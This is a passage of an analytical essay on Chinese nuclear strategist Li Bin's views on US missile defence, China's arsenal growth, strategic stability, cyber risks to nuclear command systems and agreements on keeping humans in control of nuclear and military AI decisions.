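The system grew more slowly than planned. By 2024 the United States had 44 interceptors and might expand to 64. Li and Wu now assumed four interceptors per warhead, so 64 could engage only 16 warheads. They still considered this a threat because China would have only a few warheads left after a first strike, and because the United States was adding radars that could view those warheads from new directions.

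One of these radars caused a dispute between China and South Korea. In July 2016 Washington and Seoul announced that they would deploy THAAD, an American missile defence system, in South Korea to defend against North Korean missiles. *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK* (Li 2016), an article for a South Korean newspaper, explained why the location of the system's radar worried China. A warhead is a smooth cone that reflects little radar energy from the front, but its back is uneven and reflects much more. Radars in the United States would face the front of an approaching Chinese warhead. A radar in South Korea would see the back, and might distinguish the real warhead from the decoys. It could also observe Chinese missile tests and learn what the decoys looked like.

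Li suggested that South Korea use a shorter-range radar, the Green Pine, which he said would guide the interceptors just as well against North Korea. Otherwise, China might redirect its missile tests towards the East China Sea to hide the backs of its warheads, and this would alarm South Korea.

Six months later, Sankaran and Fearey (2017) responded to Chinese analysts in general, without naming Li, in *What Really Bothers China about THAAD?*. They estimated that even under highly optimistic conditions, the radar's maximum range was about 800 kilometres, which would give it almost no ability to track Chinese missiles heading for the United States. American satellites could already detect the launches. They believed China's real fear was encirclement by the United States and its allies.

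The technical disagreement is about how much more radar energy the back of a warhead reflects than the front. Li had argued that estimates of the radar's range wrongly used the figure for the front, but he gave no figure for the back. Under the radar equation in his 2007 article, the back would have to reflect sixteen times as much as the front to double the range. Without a figure for the back, readers cannot check whether his objection overturns an estimate of 800 kilometres. In 2024, Li and Wu made a milder version of the argument, writing that China could make the backs of its decoys resemble those of real warheads, but at extra cost.

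Li also studied American views of China's deterrent in a 2018 Chinese-language article with Hu Gaochen. He cites it in his Brookings essay, where he writes that some American experts regard China's ability to retaliate as a fact the United States has to live with, while others refuse to accept it and want to reduce it through damage limitation. He also reports Chinese criticism of the Golden Dome, the missile defence system announced by the Trump administration. According to the Chinese analyst Guo Xiaobing, it is the first such system that Washington has openly aimed at its major rivals.

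### China's arsenal in 2026

China's nuclear force has changed so much since 2007 that Li's calculation for twenty mobile missiles no longer describes it. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030 (Zhang, 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*), though experts disagree about why it is growing.

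China has continued to build mobile missiles. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, a newer road-mobile missile that may carry up to three warheads. China has also built hundreds of new silos, an option that Li considered inefficient in 2001 but expected to be politically attractive.

The silos make a first strike much harder because an attacker would have to aim at least one warhead at each silo that might contain a missile. Li and Wu nevertheless argued in 2024 that changing either China's total of 500 warheads or the American total of 5,244 by half would not greatly affect how many Chinese weapons survived. Their argument probably understates the effect of the build-up, because the American total includes stored warheads that the United States could not use in a sudden attack.

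China still seems to keep most of its warheads separate from its missiles, as Li recommended in 2007. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 34 warheads may have been mounted on missiles in January 2026, some on submarines, but they call this figure very uncertain.

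## Chinese nuclear thinking, strategic stability and AI

Li's calculations about missiles depend on his view of what China's nuclear weapons are for. He set out this view briefly in his 2007 article on the DF-31 and at greater length in 2016, when China's arsenal was still small. China's nuclear buildup since then has tested that view.

### Counter nuclear coercion

Foreign analysts often describe China's strategy as minimum deterrence, meaning a force just large enough for some weapons to survive a first strike and hit back. Li argued in 2007 that "counter nuclear coercion" was a more accurate name. Both strategies need weapons that can survive, but they rest on different assumptions about how likely an attack is.

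Deterrence theory, as Li describes it, assumes that an enemy will probably attack if it becomes confident of complete success. A state that believes this must always keep a force ready to retaliate. Li considered deliberate nuclear attack a less realistic danger than miscalculation. A government that thinks it has the advantage may use nuclear threats to get its way in a crisis and then refuse the compromises that would end it.

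He gave the example of Taiwan, where he saw this temptation on every side. Some Taiwanese hoped that American nuclear superiority would stop China from using force if the island declared independence. A Chinese general expected China's nuclear weapons to keep the United States out of a war there. Some American analysts hoped missile defence would give Washington more freedom to intervene.

If China can show that some of its weapons would survive an attack, a threat to attack it is no longer convincing and loses its value as a means of coercion. China has to show this in a crisis, when an opponent would make such threats, but does not need to keep its missiles on alert the rest of the time. One sentence in the article gives the opposite aim, proving that the threat of using nuclear weapons "is credible". The next page contradicts this, so a "not" is probably missing, as it is from Li's description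 of a Chinese missile exercise.

Li does not fully explain how China would make the demonstration. China would have to convince an opponent that its missiles were well hidden, without revealing where they were. Driving the launchers out of their bases during a crisis would be visible, but Li argued against it. In practice, the strategy seems to depend on a reputation for concealment that China has built beforehand.

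### Threats and challenges

*Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016) collects essays by nine Chinese experts, including three serving or retired military officers and a researcher from the nuclear weapons academy. The English edition adds a chapter by an American, Gregory Kulacki. In the introduction, which he wrote alone, Li tries to explain why Chinese and American experts so often misunderstand each other.

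According to Li, American analysts study threats by identifying an enemy and assessing its capability and intent to do harm. To justify missile defence in East Asia, for instance, they would show that North Korea has missiles that could hit the United States, that it might want to use them, and that interceptors would help.

Chinese analysts study challenges, which are dangerous situations that may begin at home and need not involve an enemy. The Chinese government's defence white paper for 2008 covers separatist movements, natural disasters and economic insecurity as well as American arms sales to Taiwan. The Chinese word *anquan* means both security against attack and safety from accidents.

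Li illustrates the difference with the nuclear "bunker buster", a weapon for destroying buried targets that the United States considered under George W. Bush. Americans saw it as a small research project directed at countries that might acquire nuclear weapons and unrelated to China. Chinese experts objected strongly because they thought a nuclear weapon designed for fighting wars would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. China has promised not to use them first and benefits when other countries feel bound by the same restraint.

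The challenge that best explains Chinese weapons research is technical lagging, in which another country masters a military technology that China has not. When Chinese leaders heard about the neutron bomb, which releases more radiation but does less other damage, they feared it might be as large an advance as the hydrogen bomb had been over the atomic bomb. China developed the technology but then decided not to manufacture or deploy the weapon. After the United States announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, China started the 863 Plan, a national high-technology research program that included tracking American work on missile defence.

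An American who looks for capability and intent may see such research as the first step towards deployment. Li says it does not imply a decision to deploy. China's neutron bomb, which it developed but is not known to have deployed, supports his view. But a government could give the same explanation for a weapon it meant to build, and other countries would learn the truth only later.

### Deterrence and compellence

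The American strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to stop a rival from acting, from compellence, which uses a threat to force a rival to act. Deterrence protects the status quo and compellence changes it. American scholars generally regard deterrence as more legitimate and believe they can tell the two apart.

Li answers that this works for a sudden nuclear attack but not for a dispute that has lasted decades, where nobody can say who first changed the status quo. He imagines a country that seizes a neighbour's territory with conventional forces. When the neighbour prepares to retake it, the invader threatens to use nuclear weapons. The threat alone is deterrence, since it aims to prevent an attack, but combined with the invasion it is compellence, because it forces the neighbour to accept the loss of its land.

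Chinese scholars tend to look at the whole sequence, so they often do not separate deterrence from compellence. They use "nuclear deterrence" to mean roughly what Americans call nuclear coercion, and they criticize the compellence in it. Taiwan, which Li does not mention at this point, shows why the difference matters. Washington would see an American nuclear threat to prevent an invasion as deterrence, while Beijing, which regards the island as Chinese territory, would see it as an attempt to make China accept a separation.

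Li also qualifies China's promise never to join an arms race. He distinguishes two kinds of race. In one, states compete for leadership and treat the number of their weapons as a symbol of rank, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War. Li says China will not join this kind. In the other, each state builds weapons because it fears that the other's weapons make it less safe. Li accepts that China could be drawn into such a race, and that it might deploy more missiles if American missile defences threatened its ability to retaliate. He adds that it would not have to if both sides accepted that decoys could defeat the defences. He returned to the subject in a 2020 article on renewed nuclear competition for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

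### Why China is building more weapons

In the 2016 introduction, Li argued that China's arsenal was small because its leaders thought differently about what nuclear weapons are for. The other explanation he considered was that China had been too poor to build more, in which case it would try to match the United States and Russia once it could afford to.

Zhang reports that some American officials and analysts call the recent growth of China's arsenal a "strategic breakout". They believe China wants parity with the United States, is preparing to coerce its neighbours, or is building a force for limited nuclear war.

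Zhang, using Chinese-language sources, argues that China has kept its old strategy but changed its main adversary. In the 1960s it designed missiles to strike both superpowers' territory and bases. After the border clashes of 1969 it concentrated on the Soviet Union. Its leaders considered the 1980s force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they then stopped building and producing nuclear material for weapons. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main adversary. Zhang argues that Chinese leaders set the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, chiefly because they doubted that the old one would survive an American strike and get past American defences.

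This supports Li's view of the motive, since the aim is still to be able to retaliate, but it weakens his use of history. Zhang writes that the force of the 1980s had almost no capacity to strike the United States, which was then close to being an ally. If so, the decades in which China kept few weapons are poor evidence of how many it thought it needed against Washington. The timing of the book on Chinese restraint is also awkward, because it appeared just as the leadership was deciding on a much larger force. Li (2015) did write, in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, that some aspects of the country's nuclear policy had changed significantly in recent years.

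The greatest difficulty for counter nuclear coercion is the readiness of China's nuclear forces, more than their numbers. The US Defense Department says that China has begun to build a launch-on-warning capability, which would let it fire its missiles before incoming warheads arrive. Such a force has to be ready at all times, and Li had argued that China did not need one. A government that invests in one probably takes the risk of a surprise attack more seriously than Li did in 2007. But China still appears to keep most of its warheads off its missiles, so the change is incomplete.

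Li's former co-editor Zhao (2024) compares political and technical causes of the buildup and examines how China makes such decisions at home. He also reports that Chinese officials are saying increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they deal with nuclear issues. If politics is driving the buildup, better decoys or harder-to-find missiles would not be enough to end it.

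*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) describes how the Chinese and American governments see each other. Beijing describes its own weapons as a deterrent against nuclear threats only, and believes that the United States wants to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Washington denies this and says its main nuclear aim towards China is to deter Chinese first use, which worries it more as China expands its arsenal without explanation. American strategists also expect that if China were losing a conventional war, it would threaten nuclear escalation to make the United States back down. Each side therefore suspects the other of nuclear coercion, which Li says China's weapons exist to counter.

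Li defends the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. In his Brookings essay, he writes that more Chinese weapons generally help ensure that both China and the United States can retaliate, which keeps their relationship stable. He thinks some American experts object because they are used to nuclear superiority over China. He concedes that the old arsenal was so small that it could hardly have survived an attack.

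His own figures give this some support. In 2016 he cited the classic estimate that about 100 surviving weapons are enough to deter a nuclear attack. China had roughly 290 warheads in 2019, so more than a third would have had to survive, and most of the 290 were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. With 1,000 warheads, only one in ten would have to survive. But Li does not say at what point further growth would stop serving retaliation, and without a limit his argument could justify an arsenal of almost any size.

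The Chinese government gives no limit either. Chatham House, a British research institute, noted before the May 2026 summit in Beijing that American negotiators wanted to discuss the increase and that China had already refused. Secrecy made sense for a country that relied on quantitative ambiguity, but it is harder to justify now that satellites can see hundreds of silos. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Li's colleague Wu Riqiang argues that China could move from secrecy towards reassuring other countries as it gains confidence that its arsenal would survive an attack.

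### Two meanings of strategic stability

Li's Brookings essay, published after 31 May 2025 judging by an article it cites, divides Chinese experts on strategic stability into two schools. The holistic school, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, defines strategic stability as general stability between countries, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. This school has more influence among diplomats and scholars of international relations. Li says this may explain why Chinese participants often put general topics on the agenda of nuclear talks.

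The reductionist school uses "strategic stability" more narrowly, to mean a situation where states have little incentive to launch a nuclear attack or race to build arms. Li places himself in this school, along with the military scholar Lu Yin, who wrote the chapter on strategic stability in the 2016 book. Li says the school has somewhat narrower academic influence but more targeted views.

In 2026 the two governments adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in a sense close to the holistic one. At the Beijing summit on 14 May, Xi Jinping proposed a "constructive strategic stability relationship" and Donald Trump endorsed it, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). Da Wei, who directs CISS, where Li is a fellow, explains in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* (2026) that the phrase does not refer to nuclear détente. An agreement on "strategic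 stability" therefore need not commit either country to strategic stability as Li understands it.

Li's main complaint is that the United States wants to talk about strategic stability while building weapons that undermine it. His latest example is the Golden Dome missile defence system. One explanation he offers is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour stability but cannot stop their government from planning and deploying such systems. He concludes that, from China's perspective, China must make its deterrent more credible.

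He also blames the United States for obstructing the talks, citing the Cox Report among other examples. A series of conferences on arms control ran from 1998 to 2016 at an institute in Monterey, California. Li writes that after 2001 the Bush administration asked the organisers to take strategic stability off the agenda. In 2018 Washington imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the Chinese military's equipment department for buying Russian arms. Li says the department and its units had supplied much of the expertise for the dialogues.

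The United States has long said that its homeland missile defences are defensive and not directed at China. Li does not consider this a real explanation, and the declared purpose of the Golden Dome has made the claim harder to maintain. A stronger American argument is that if Washington accepted that it could not escape Chinese nuclear retaliation, Beijing might feel safer using conventional force against its neighbours, some of which are American allies. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Zhao notes that American officials also defend damage limitation as a rational use of superior military capabilities.

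Li reports the argument about conventional war but does not answer it. He could reply that the United States is already vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, whether or not it admits this. But that would not reassure an ally that fears a conventional attack, and Li's definition of stability leaves this problem out because it covers only nuclear attacks and arms races.

### Cyber intrusions into nuclear command

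Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, are the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and give or withhold nuclear orders. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began a joint project on how computer intrusions into these systems could start a war. The two teams met in Washington, Beijing and Shanghai, held more than ten online seminars, and consulted experts from both countries, as well as officials. They used only public sources and checked the English and Chinese texts against each other word by word.

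Li was one of seven named authors of Perkovich and colleagues' April 2021 report and one of four members of its Chinese team. The report does not identify his contribution.

Their central concern is that one side may mistake spying for preparation to attack. A government has good reason to break into a rival's NC3 systems to learn whether the rival is preparing to launch, but the same access could let it disable those systems later. Officials who discover an intruder cannot easily tell its purpose. In a crisis, they may assume the worst and might feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before they lose control of them. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites or networks, because an attack meant to disrupt only the conventional forces could also disrupt the nuclear ones. A third party might also break in and pose as one of the two governments.

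The report proposes that each country put cyber operations under strict political, technical and legal oversight, and that only senior leaders be allowed to authorise those that target NC3. It also discusses a promise to stay out of the core of each other's systems. The two sides could agree on a general description of that core, or each could give the other a list of protected components. Alternatively, a country that detected an intrusion could notify the other, which would be expected to withdraw.

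The Chinese participants generally welcomed such a promise, while the Americans mostly thought it unwise or impractical, since a list of protected components would show a rival where to look. The Americans stressed the value of another proposal, that each government control hackers on its territory or under its direction, but the Chinese doubted that this was feasible in the political climate of the time.

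The paper mentions AI only briefly. As nuclear states add AI to their warning, reconnaissance and command systems, those systems will become more complicated and perhaps harder for their operators to understand. An operator who cannot explain a fault may be more inclined to suspect that an enemy caused it.

### Human control over nuclear use

Li appears to have written little about AI. His Brookings essay covers it in one paragraph and part of the conclusion, and the works he cites on the subject are all by other people. He reports that Chinese scholars recognise that AI makes armed forces more efficient but worry that it could accidentally escalate a crisis. They agree that humans should make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Li sees no major obstacles to a consensus between Beijing and Washington on this point.

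Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed at their November 2024 meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Li's essay came later but does not mention their statement. He may have had a more formal agreement in mind.

Beijing has since given the subject more attention. In November 2025 it published an arms control white paper with its first chapter on space, cyberspace and AI (Jiang, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). A year later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen points out that neither government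 has explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

During the same visit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and made no arms control commitments.

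A promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons is relatively easy to make because neither country has to give up a weapon. Both can still use AI in the early-warning systems that inform those decisions, and the promise does not limit the uncrewed submarine-hunting vessels that worry Li and Wu.
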